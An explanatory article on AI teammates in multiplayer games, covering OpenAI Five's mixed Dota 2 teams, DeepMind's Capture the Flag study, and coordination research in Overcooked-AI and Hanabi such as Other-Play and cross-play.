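# AI teammates in multiplayer games and how to make them help rather than dominate

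## What it means for an AI to play on a human's team

An AI teammate controls its own character in a multiplayer game, on the same team as a human player. It follows the same rules as the person, and the two win or lose together. OpenAI showed an early example in 2019, when OpenAI Five, its system for the battle-arena game *Dota 2*, played in mixed teams with people. By June 2026, the studio Krafton was testing a talking squadmate in the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*. In an interview with NVIDIA, Krafton called it a "co-playable character" to distinguish it from ordinary non-player characters.

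An agent that plays well can still be a poor partner. It may misread what its human teammate is trying to do. It may also dominate, doing so much of the work or making so many of the decisions that the human's play hardly matters. Much of the research on AI teammates concerns how to make them help without dominating.

### Teammates, opponents, companions and advisers

For most of their history, game-playing programs were opponents. Teammates came later and are still fairly rare. Zhu, Risi and colleagues (2021), in *Player-AI Interaction*, examined 38 computer games in which the player interacts with a neural network. The network was an apprentice for the player to train in 34% of them, a competitor in 26%, a teammate in 21% and a designer of game content in 19%. The oldest teammate game in the set dates from 2014. Their guess is that this role makes the highest technical demands, since the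 network has to anticipate the player well enough to reach a common goal. (Their category is a loose one. It includes *Evolution*, where the player assembles a stick-figure creature from bones and muscles and the network then improves it, so there is no second character standing next to the player.)

A scripted companion is a separate character on the player's side, but its designers write its behaviour by hand and can bend the game's rules to protect the player from its mistakes. Ellie, who accompanies the hero of *The Last of Us*, is invisible to enemies. Max Dyckhoff, an engineer at the studio Naughty Dog, was quoted in Game Developer (2014) explaining that if Ellie could jump out of cover and give the player away, players would curse her, and the relationship the game depends on would break. In a match against real people, the other team can see and shoot an AI teammate, and its blunders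 can lose the game for its partner.

Then there are advisers, which only talk. Xbox's *Your Personal Gaming Sidekick Awaits* introduced Gaming Copilot, an assistant that players can ask about what is happening on their screen or what to play next. It does not play alongside them. (Xbox has since retreated from part of the plan: GeekWire reported in 2026 that its new chief executive, Asha Sharma, had decided to wind down Copilot on mobile and stop developing it for consoles.)

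Research papers often use the word "team" for advisers and teammates alike, which makes their results hard to compare. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams by how the team worked. In the largest cluster, a group of 18 studies they call AI Assistant, the AI makes a recommendation and the human makes the final decision. By contrast, they coded studies of people playing the car-football game *Rocket League* with an AI as teams in which either partner could do any part of the job and leadership was shared. Hughes and Habli doubt that insights transfer freely between such different teams. A *Rocket League* player, for example, can't reject an AI teammate's bad hit the way a person can reject bad advice.

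### How an agent learns to play

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the game and outputs an action. Developers usually train the policy through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, rather than write it themselves. They choose a reward, which is a number attached to events in the game, such as points for a goal. As the agent plays, the training program adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. This process often continues for millions of steps.

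When two players cooperate, both usually receive the same reward. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, write the quantity that each agent learns to maximise as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,R(s^{t},a_1^{t},a_2^{t})\right]$$

Here $s^t$ is the state of the game at step $t$, $a_1^t$ and $a_2^t$ are the two players' actions, and $R$ is the shared reward. The factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later reward count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many games. The players' actions matter only through the reward they produce. If that reward depends only on the result, an agent that does everything while its partner watches earns as much as one that shares the work and gets the same result.

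An agent needs other players to train with, and people are too slow and expensive to play millions of games. The common solution is self-play, in which the agent trains only against or alongside copies of itself. This can produce very strong players without any human taking part.

### Why a partner's mistake is worse than a rival's

Agents trained by self-play mostly do well against human opponents, despite having practised only with copies of themselves, and some have performed impressively against experts at Go and *StarCraft*. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argue in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that competition itself protects these agents from their inexperience with people.

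In a zero-sum game such as Go, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Carroll and colleagues give a small example in which the agent moves left or right and the human then does the same. The agent assumes the human will make the most damaging reply, so it goes right, where it is guaranteed at least 3 points. If the human blunders, the agent gets 7.

In a common-payoff game, all players on the team receive the same score. Suppose the agent expects the human to reply helpfully. It goes left, because the best joint result, worth 8, is on that side. But the human picks the wrong branch, and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

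Let $u(a,h)$ be the agent's payoff when it does $a$ and the human does $h$. A competitive agent chooses $a$ to maximize $\min_h u(a,h)$, so no human reply can push its payoff below that value. An agent that counts on a perfect partner chooses $a$ to maximize $\max_h u(a,h)$, which is the most it can get from that choice. Other human replies can give less, and nothing in the calculation limits how much less.

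An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing alone. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that in a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy has a guaranteed worst case, whichever equilibrium the opponent has learned. Team games offer no such guarantee, and some of their equilibria are very bad. If nobody on a team sends signals or pays attention to them, a player who starts signalling is ignored and a player who starts paying attention learns nothing, so neither has a reason to change. Agents that avoid this trap may still settle on arbitrary conventions that work only if both partners share them, and a human who has just joined the team won't know them.

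### Overcooked-AI and Hanabi

Much of the research on this problem uses two games. The first, Overcooked-AI, is Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the commercial game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with the square in front, for example to pick up an onion. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. The researchers scored games of 400 steps.

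What makes this hard is the floor plan, and there are five standard ones:

- **Cramped Room** is so tight that the cooks keep bumping into each other.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** puts one cook in a better place for filling pots and the other in a better place for delivering.
- **Coordination Ring** is a narrow loop, where cooks who circulate in opposite directions collide.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone.
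- **Counter Circuit** has a long way round to the pots, and the efficient trick, which is not obvious, is to pass onions over the counter in the middle.

In Overcooked-AI both players can see everything. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five people, players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's hand except their own, which is the one they most need to see. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

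On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight information tokens and points out all of another player's cards of one colour or one rank ("your first and third cards are red"). The team regains a token when a player discards a card or completes a stack. Players sometimes play a card without knowing what it is. If the card does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when all the stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or one round after the deck runs out. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all three lives.

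Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to tell everyone the colour and rank of every card they need. Good players work out the rest by considering why a partner acted as they did. Suppose a teammate points out a player's only red card without mentioning its rank. The player can reason that the hint would be pointless unless the card were playable now, and play it. This works between people even in a first game, but it depends on each player having a fair idea of how the other thinks. An agent that has only played with copies of itself may misjudge how a human thinks.

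Researchers like using games to study human-AI teams because the rules are fixed and the computer can log every move, so they can repeat a partnership many times and check who did what. Zhu and colleagues add that games are about the player's experience, whereas most research on how people interact with AI has looked at productivity.

### Winning, coordinating and leaving the human a part

A developer might want an AI teammate to do any of three things. It could help the team win. It could coordinate with the human, fitting its actions to what this particular person is doing. And it could leave the human a meaningful part, so that the person's choices and actions affect how the game goes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, draw a similar distinction, writing that success may mean winning, coordinating or "sustaining a believable interaction", depending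 on the task. (Their last item is about how convincing a character is, which is a different matter from how much it leaves the player to do.)

A team can score well without coordinating. Biswas and colleagues point out that in a kitchen like Counter Circuit, one cook can make all the soup while the other stands idle, and the score can be much the same as if they had worked together. If the idle cook is the human, the team has done well without that person contributing anything.

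Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, describe an agent and a human on either side of an obstacle that only the agent can move. Their task is to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle towards the human, walk through and take the coin, or pull the obstacle towards itself so that the human can walk through and take it. The team completes the task either way, but Gao and colleagues think the human may well prefer the second. They train agents to increase human gain, which is how much more of their own goals the person achieves with the agent's help than in a stated baseline.

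Coordination can also conflict with the score. In a version of Overcooked with tomatoes as well as onions, described in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), tomato soup takes many extra moves, so a team that only wants points should stick to onions. But a person may simply dislike onions and keep fetching tomatoes. A partner that went along with this would be coordinating well and scoring below the maximum. The agent in the example had trained with partners that made only onion soup. It ignored the tomatoes and put onions in with them, which produced mixed soups worth nothing. (Whether an agent should go along with the tomatoes is less clear if the person does want points and has just misjudged the recipe. The moves look the same.)

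A human can also have plenty to do and still get very little help from the partner. In one setting of Asymmetric Advantages, where training had gone badly, an agent that Carroll and colleagues built left most of the hard work to its simulated human partner. PCGamesN's *PUBG's new AI teammate is somehow more useless than my friends* describes a similar problem with Krafton's squadmate. The squadmate marked an enemy, but when the reviewer asked it to attack, it replied that there were no enemies in sight. The reviewer could see two and shot both. This is one annoyed player's account of one session, but the problem it describes is clearly not an AI taking over.

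*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an AI's contributions alone cannot create a sense of teamwork, because people also need to feel that their own actions matter to the outcome. Some player studies are consistent with this. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a virtual-reality companion that solved the puzzle by itself gave players the lowest workload but a worse game. Participants in *It depends on where AI is used* (2026) accepted AI that added to their play but objected when the same capability seemed to take over judgment or choice.

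People may not like an AI teammate even if it scores well with other AIs. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played eight games of Hanabi, four with one AI and four with another. The AIs that scored better with unfamiliar AI partners did not necessarily get better ratings from human players.

Even a win by a mixed team may not show that its humans and AI agents coordinated well. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2019 that such teams had done well at *Dota 2*, but warned that the advantage might have come mostly from the agents' individual skill rather than from coordination.

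## Agents trained to win, placed on human teams

The mixed *Dota 2* teams that Carroll and colleagues had in mind came out of an OpenAI project to beat human players, and OpenAI added cooperation with people late. On 13 April 2019, at an event called the Finals, OpenAI Five won two games in a row against OG, the reigning world champions. OpenAI also put people and bots on the same team there for a show match, and five days later it let the public play alongside the bots.

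*Dota 2* is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. Games last about 45 minutes.

### Practice with copies of itself

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which five copies of one neural network each controlled one of five heroes. Each copy received nearly the same input, about 16,000 values describing the game, plus a marker for which hero it controlled. It picked an action 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times in a game.

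The network learned by self-play. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older versions, so that it could still beat strategies it had already overcome. OpenAI (2019) reported that the training amounted to about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

Playing against older versions gave the network some variety in its opponents, but the same network always controlled the other four heroes on its side, so it had never trained with a human teammate.

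From game to game, the training program changed which heroes played together, what they bought, and how much gold, armour and speed they started with. A teammate might therefore be weak or oddly equipped, but it still made decisions just as the agent would have. This variation may be part of why the agents later coped with people, but OpenAI did not report testing that.

OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and OpenAI also removed a few items that let one player control several units. The company had tried a pool of up to 25 heroes. With the added heroes, the agents reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but not professional level in time for the match against OG. The small pool helped mixed teams because human partners had to pick from the same 17 heroes, so the agents had already practised beside every hero a person could choose.

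### Team spirit

A win gave every hero on the team a reward of 5 points, but an agent also gained and lost points during the game. For example, it gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold its hero collected and lost 1 point when its hero died. Many of these smaller rewards and penalties applied only to the individual hero. An agent that counts only its own points has little immediate reason to give up anything for a teammate.

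Berner and colleagues dealt with this through a setting called team spirit, written $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1. If $\rho_i$ is the reward that hero $i$ earned by itself and $\bar\rho$ is the average over the five heroes, then the agent running hero $i$ receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Suppose hero A dies holding off the enemy, which lets teammate B collect 300 gold, and nothing happens to the other three. If we ignore everything else in the reward, A earns −1 and B earns 300 × 0.006 = 1.8. The team average is (−1 + 1.8) / 5 = 0.16.

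| Team spirit | A, who dies | B, who gets the gold | Each of the other three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.652 | 1.308 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | −0.072 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, A's death pays off for A only when team spirit is above about 0.86.

OpenAI started team spirit at 0.3 and raised it to 1 over the course of training. A setting of 1 matched OpenAI's goal, the success of the whole team, but it also gave an agent points whenever a teammate on the far side of the map did something clever. That made it hard to tell during training which action had earned the points. In short test runs, a team spirit of 0 did best at the beginning, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to do best later in training, which those runs did not cover.

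At full team spirit, 300 gold is worth the same to an agent whichever hero picks it up. The agent is therefore willing to sacrifice its own hero's life, and just as willing to sacrifice a teammate's. The formula also gives it no reason to leave a teammate something to do, so it should take the gold whenever it can get it a little sooner. This did no harm in training because the teammates were copies of the agent and couldn't get bored.

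### The show match and the Arena

Four *Dota 2* commentators played in the show match, with Sheever and Blitz against Capitalist and ODPixel. Each pair had three bots on its team, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. OpenAI had considered holding a similar match at The International, the game's yearly championship, but had assumed the bots would need special training for it. The bots played without any special training, and OpenAI wrote that it was very surprised at how well they did.

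The public event, OpenAI Five Arena, ran from 18 to 21 April. People could play against the bots or with them. In competitive mode the bots won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. (Humans abandoned 3,140 of those games, some of them straight after the teams had chosen heroes, and Berner and colleagues counted these as wins. Without them the figure is 99.0%.)

Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reprints OpenAI's tally of 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. WIN.gg reports that 18,689 people played them. Even if every game had only one human in it, that is almost two games each, so a fair number of people must have played more than once. They may have liked their AI teammates, or they may just have wanted more time with a famous bot before it went offline.

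OpenAI's tally includes a win rate for the competitive games but only a count of the cooperative ones, so it doesn't show how often the mixed teams won. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* makes this easy to miss because it gives the 99.4% competitive win rate right after a total of 42,729 games that includes both modes.

During the Arena weekend, OpenAI's developers answered questions in a Reddit thread opened by nadipity, a member of the team. They planned to publish an analysis of the results that would include the cooperative games. When asked whether the bots behaved differently alongside people, one developer replied that the team hadn't "fully researched" the mode yet and hoped the Arena would provide data. The technical paper published later that year reports Arena results only for competitive games, and no cooperative win rate seems to have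 appeared elsewhere.

The bots didn't learn from their human partners either, because OpenAI had frozen the network before the event. The developer who answered the question about cooperative mode also said the *Dota* team had no immediate plans to work on cooperation with people, though a colleague said he would love to.

### What it was like to play with them

OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported by the bots, learned from playing beside them and generally had fun. It had picked the testers itself and gave no numbers.

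In the best-known account, Sheever said that a bot playing the hero Viper "gave his life for me at some point". She joked that it must have thought she knew what she was doing, when she obviously didn't, and added that she rarely gets that sort of faith from human teammates.

Her joke may be close to what happened. In all of its training games, the bot had played beside copies of itself, which did know what they were doing. Backing a copy in a risky fight would often have been right, and at full team spirit the bot lost little by dying if the team gained. With Sheever, the same habit may have wasted a life, but she liked it anyway. A player can enjoy a teammate's loyalty even when it hurts the score, which is one reason to be careful about treating a good review as evidence of good coordination.

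People on these teams couldn't send the bots messages. The inputs that Berner and colleagues list include no chat, speech or map alerts from players. Irpan (2018), writing about an earlier version of OpenAI Five, explained that the bots could cooperate without messages because each one sees the state of its teammates' heroes. If a teammate has just lost mana (the resource that powers spells) and one of its spells has started to recharge, it has cast that spell. The bots could infer what a person's hero had done in the same way. But a player who called for a retreat would have seen the bots carry on as if they were ignoring the call.

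The bots' habits also differed from those of human players. People tend to assign each hero to an area of the map and change it only occasionally, whereas OpenAI Five moved its heroes around much more. It was also quicker to use abilities that take a long time to recharge, and it would attack with a badly hurt hero when most people would back off. Wards are items that let a team see part of the map, so placing several together is mostly a waste. In nadipity's thread, a player asked why the bots sometimes put four in the same spot. One developer suggested that they were making room for more valuable items. A human teammate who needed to see somewhere else had to place wards there themselves.

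Detailed accounts of cooperative games that went badly are hard to find, but this is only weak evidence that the games went well. OpenAI published praise from a handful of people, and nobody has reported ratings from the thousands who played in the Arena.

### DeepMind's Capture the Flag tournament

DeepMind collected better evidence on this point. *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a version of the shooter *Quake III Arena*. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to base, and the team with more captures wins. The researchers trained a population of agents together, so an agent's partner wasn't always a copy of itself.

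Forty people then played in a tournament that randomly mixed humans and agents, both as teammates and as opponents. The agents won more often than the humans. No team of two humans beat a pair of agents, while teams of one human and one agent did so about 5% of the time. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players.

This evidence is stronger than OpenAI's testimonials because the same people had tried both kinds of partner, but players may well call a teammate collaborative because it keeps capturing flags. The 5% is also weak evidence of collaboration, since replacing a weak player with a strong one should improve a team's chances even if the teammates ignore each other.

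### Skill or coordination

OpenAI wrote that it had turned a competitive AI into a cooperative one with little effort. It concluded from this that future systems could be very beneficial for people, given active work on them. Carroll and colleagues' doubt about individual skill counts against this conclusion, and they extended that doubt to the Capture the Flag teams.

The competitive games give a rough idea of how much a bot's individual ability could help a team. A team that wins with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$. Suppose that each player adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the team's odds, whoever the teammates are, and that the humans are all about equally good. Teams of five bots won 7,215 games against teams of five humans and lost 42, which puts the logarithm of their odds at $\ln(7215/42)$, or about 5.15. Replacing one human with a bot would therefore add about 1.03 to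 the logarithm of a team's odds.

If three bots and two people played against five people, the bots' advantage would be 3 × 1.03, or about 3.09, which corresponds to a win rate of about 96%. A single bot with four people would win about 74% of the time. The assumption is crude, but it gives a baseline for judging how well bots and people cooperate. If OpenAI had announced that mixed teams beat human teams in 95% of their games, that would have been about what we'd expect from skill alone.

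Coordination would show up as a departure from this prediction. One way to write it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = S_{\text{own}} - S_{\text{opp}} + c\,(m_{\text{own}} - m_{\text{opp}})$$

where $S$ is the summed skill of a team's five players, $m$ is the number of human-bot pairs on the team, and $c$ is what each such pair adds or takes away beyond the skill of its members. If $c$ is zero, the bots are just strong players who happen to be on the person's side. If it is negative, humans and bots get in each other's way, or the bots lose some of the smoothness they have among themselves.

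The show match could not have measured $c$. Each team had two people and three bots, so both had six human-bot pairs and the last term cancels. Repeating the match would only have shown which pair of commentators was better. To estimate $c$, researchers would need to have the same people play in all-human teams and in mixed ones, against a common set of opponents. DeepMind's random mixing comes much closer to this than anything OpenAI reported.

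To OpenAI's credit, its agents by all accounts did not break down when they were given human teammates, although they had never had one before. But *Dota 2* is fairly forgiving of poor coordination, because a hero can do many useful things alone, such as collecting gold, attacking a building or killing a weakened enemy. A strong agent has much less room to make up for a partner it doesn't understand in a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup without the other, which is why Carroll and colleagues studied the question in *Overcooked*.

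Evidence other than win rates could also help. OpenAI could have taken a recorded moment from a cooperative game, changed only what the person's hero was doing, and rerun the frozen network to see whether the bots acted differently. Berner and colleagues had trained small add-on networks suited to this test, which predicted which enemy buildings each hero was about to help destroy. In the first game against OG, two heroes' predictions for a tower rose as they attacked it and fell back to zero when human opponents chased them off. The same predictions could show whether the bots joined in when a human teammate started attacking a tower, or went on with what they were doing.

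## Why agents trained with copies of themselves misread people

Most team games offer several good ways to divide the work or pass on information. Early in self-play, the two copies of the agent happen to settle on one of them. Each copy then gets more reward by fitting in with the other's habit, so training strengthens the habit, and the alternatives gradually disappear from the games the agent plays.

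The trained network's actions work only if its partner keeps to the habit, so in effect it acts as if everyone will, even though it may contain no explicit prediction of what its partner will do. When a person does something else, the game soon reaches a situation that never came up in training. The network still outputs an action, but it was never trained to choose a good one there, and the next situation is likely to be just as unfamiliar.

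*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that have to avoid running into each other. Two robots from the same training run always swerve to compatible sides. But each run picks its side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

The robots' choice of side is a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with more than one solution.

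### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same one, they get its payoff, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they get nothing.

If the partner pulls lever $k$ with probability $q_k$, and a match on it scores $r_k$, then pulling it scores $r_k q_k$ on average. At the start of self-play, both copies pull levers roughly at random, so each 1.0 lever is worth about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. Suppose that by chance the copies start pulling lever 4 in 12% of games. Lever 4 is now worth 0.12, more than any other, so training makes both copies pull it more often, which raises its value again. They end up pulling it every time and scoring 1.0. Another training run might end on lever 7. The copies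 don't settle on the 0.9 lever because it starts with a lower value.

Agents paired with copies of themselves earn 1.0, the highest possible score, so the problem only appears when we pair agents from two different runs. These agents have a 1 in 9 chance of having settled on the same lever, and they earn 0.11 on average. Two strangers who both pull the 0.9 lever earn 0.9 every time, and it is the only lever they can both single out from the payoffs alone.

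A player doesn't need much faith in the stranger for this to be the right choice. If the stranger pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks among the other nine at random, the 0.9 lever is worth $0.9p$ and each of the others $(1-p)/9$. The 0.9 lever is better whenever $p$ is above about 11%. (Practising with a large group of self-play agents wouldn't reveal this, as Treutlein and colleagues point out, because none of them ever pulls it.)

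Real levers have positions and colours, and people might agree on the leftmost one. The lever game deliberately leaves such cues out.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a change to self-play that finds the 0.9 lever. It relies on the game's symmetries, which are ways of swapping labels that leave the game unchanged. We can shuffle the nine 1.0 levers without changing the game, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever would change the rewards.

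Before each training game, the program draws a random symmetry for each player and relabels what that player sees and does. If $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $J$ is the team's average score, the agent learns the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's part after relabelling. An agent that settles on lever 4 now has a partner whose "lever 4" could be any of the nine, so it earns 0.11. The 0.9 lever stays put under every shuffle and earns 0.9.

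*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that the symmetries in Hanabi are the 120 possible orderings of its five colours. Carroll and colleagues mention self-play agents that hinted "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was playable. During Other-Play training, the partner may see those colours as green and blue, so the code stops working.

To check whether this helped, Hu and colleagues used cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. It is a cheap diagnosis. If agents produced by the same method can't play with one another, they are unlikely to manage with people. Some of their agents also had an extra training task, predicting whether a card was playable or safe to discard. The average Hanabi scores, out of 25, were:

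| Training | With its training partner | Cross-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column barely changes, so a developer looking only at it couldn't tell that the plain self-play agents were nearly useless to unfamiliar partners. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". The prediction task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, probably because it pushed agents to act on what they knew about the cards.

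Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Players kept their points after losing their lives, unlike in the standard scoring. The study was small, but the difference was large. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so playing well with such similar agents evidently didn't prepare it for people.

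Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on labels. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card", a convention that shuffling the colours cannot remove.

Other-Play can also leave a tie between incompatible policies. In a game that Treutlein and colleagues describe, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. A match earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1. The players can only guess in the first round, but if they match, they can match again by both repeating their lever or both switching. Either rule earns 0.5 points on average, and Other-Play rates them equally. If one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match leads to a mismatch in the second, and the average is −0.5.

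Treutlein and colleagues prove that a shared tie-breaking rule solves this problem, and they build one from a randomly initialised network that scores each policy. But they call this fix unsatisfactory because all the developers would have to agree on the same network beforehand, and strangers lack that kind of arbitrary agreement. People would presumably just keep choosing the lever that worked.

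Finally, someone has to tell the program what the game's symmetries are. This is easy for Hanabi's colours, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) notes that finding a game's symmetries is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them, including equivalences that go beyond relabelling.

### The Overcooked experiments

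The founding experiment on this problem with real people came a little earlier, in the five Overcooked kitchens. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing together online and kept between 12 and 17 games for each kitchen. They divided the games into two sets and trained a network on each to imitate the players, by predicting a person's next action from a description of the kitchen. One imitator became a practice partner for agents. The other was the human proxy, which took the place of a person in tests. (The imitators sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same place.)

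Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of three, and agents trained with the imitator. In the population, every agent practised with every other, and an altered copy of the best periodically replaced the worst. In most kitchens, the agents trained with the imitator had to begin with self-play, because those paired with a competent imitator from the start let it do the cooking and never became good at the game.

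The self-play and population agents scored very well with their usual partners. With the human proxy, they struggled even to match the imitator's score, while the agents that had practised with an imitator did much better. The proxy was a weaker player than the agents, which could have explained the drop. To check this, the researchers also trained agents directly with the proxy to see how much a partner that knew it well could score. The self-play agents scored far less than that.

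A planning program failed in a similar way. At each step it calculated a nearly optimal plan for both cooks, made its own first move and then planned again. It did very well with a copy of itself and badly with the proxy, apparently because its plans relied on the other cook never wasting a step.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. In the published bar charts, the agent that had practised with the imitator scored higher than both others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Across all kitchens, its lead over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. In some kitchens, people scored higher with it than pairs of people did.

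This is weaker than the result in simulation, and it depends partly on which games are counted. The researchers excluded 41 games after reviewing them by hand. In many of these, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. With those games included, the lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The experiment is decent evidence that training an agent with even a crude model of people helps, but it doesn't show a large advantage with real people.

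### Waiting at the wrong pot

Carroll and colleagues also described, more speculatively, how the partnerships failed. The Asymmetric Advantages layout has two pots, and the self-play agents had learned to use only the top one, while people used both. The agent would wait for its partner to deliver a soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually played as if both cooks would circulate in the same direction for a given part of the job. People had no such preference. When someone came the other way, the agent kept walking into them until they moved. The agent trained with the imitator was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but when carrying onions it tended to adapt to the person's choice of direction.

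In Cramped Room, the agents always took the same path to deliver a soup, even when a person blocked it and another path was open. People learned to stand somewhere else. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why self-play agents did less badly with people than with the proxy, which couldn't learn during a game. A team can therefore score respectably because the person has learned to keep out of the agent's way.

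### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar kitchens

The imitator was also erratic, so practising with it took the agent into many more situations than self-play did. That variety might explain the results, because it could have helped even if the imitator had been nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they thought it unlikely, partly because their population agents still failed when they should also have been more robust.

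Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested the idea directly. They trained ten agents by self-play, paired them up and saved every tenth position from the games that followed. Each agent then continued to train with its own copy, but started its games from those saved positions. The agents therefore practised in the messes that strangers create without ever training with a stranger. The average scores were:

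| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play after training from saved positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In the first two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents did almost as well with strangers as with their own copies. Gessler and colleagues conclude that these kitchens have few good strategies for agents to disagree about, and that the failures elsewhere come mostly from unfamiliar positions. They consider the original game unsuitable for testing coordination between strangers.

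This seems right for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play almost disappeared. It is less convincing for the other two. After the extra training, agents paired with their own copies scored 269 in Coordination Ring and 184 in Counter Circuit, while agents paired with strangers still scored 71 and 44 points lower.

The near-perfect scores at the top of the table also don't guarantee that agents will play well with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, for example, Carroll's self-play agent waited at the wrong pot. If every training run produces the same habit, cross-play won't reveal a problem, even when people behave differently. When Gessler and colleagues played with Carroll's agents in Cramped Room, they found that putting plates on several counters could leave the agents standing in a corner or repeatedly picking up and putting down the same onion.

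The *Button Game* shows how an agent can fail without any disagreement over conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two bulbs, and whichever button she presses, the bulb that lights up reveals the animal to Bob. But a Bob that trained with an Alice who always pressed button 3 has never seen the other buttons' bulbs, so he guesses badly when a new Alice presses button 5.

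To test conventions properly, Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens where only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can signal it to the other or give up points to display it. In a simple version, self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with partners they hadn't trained with, since wrong deliveries lose points. Training from saved positions raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17, and Other-Play raised it only to 4. The self-play agents had come to rely on private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter.

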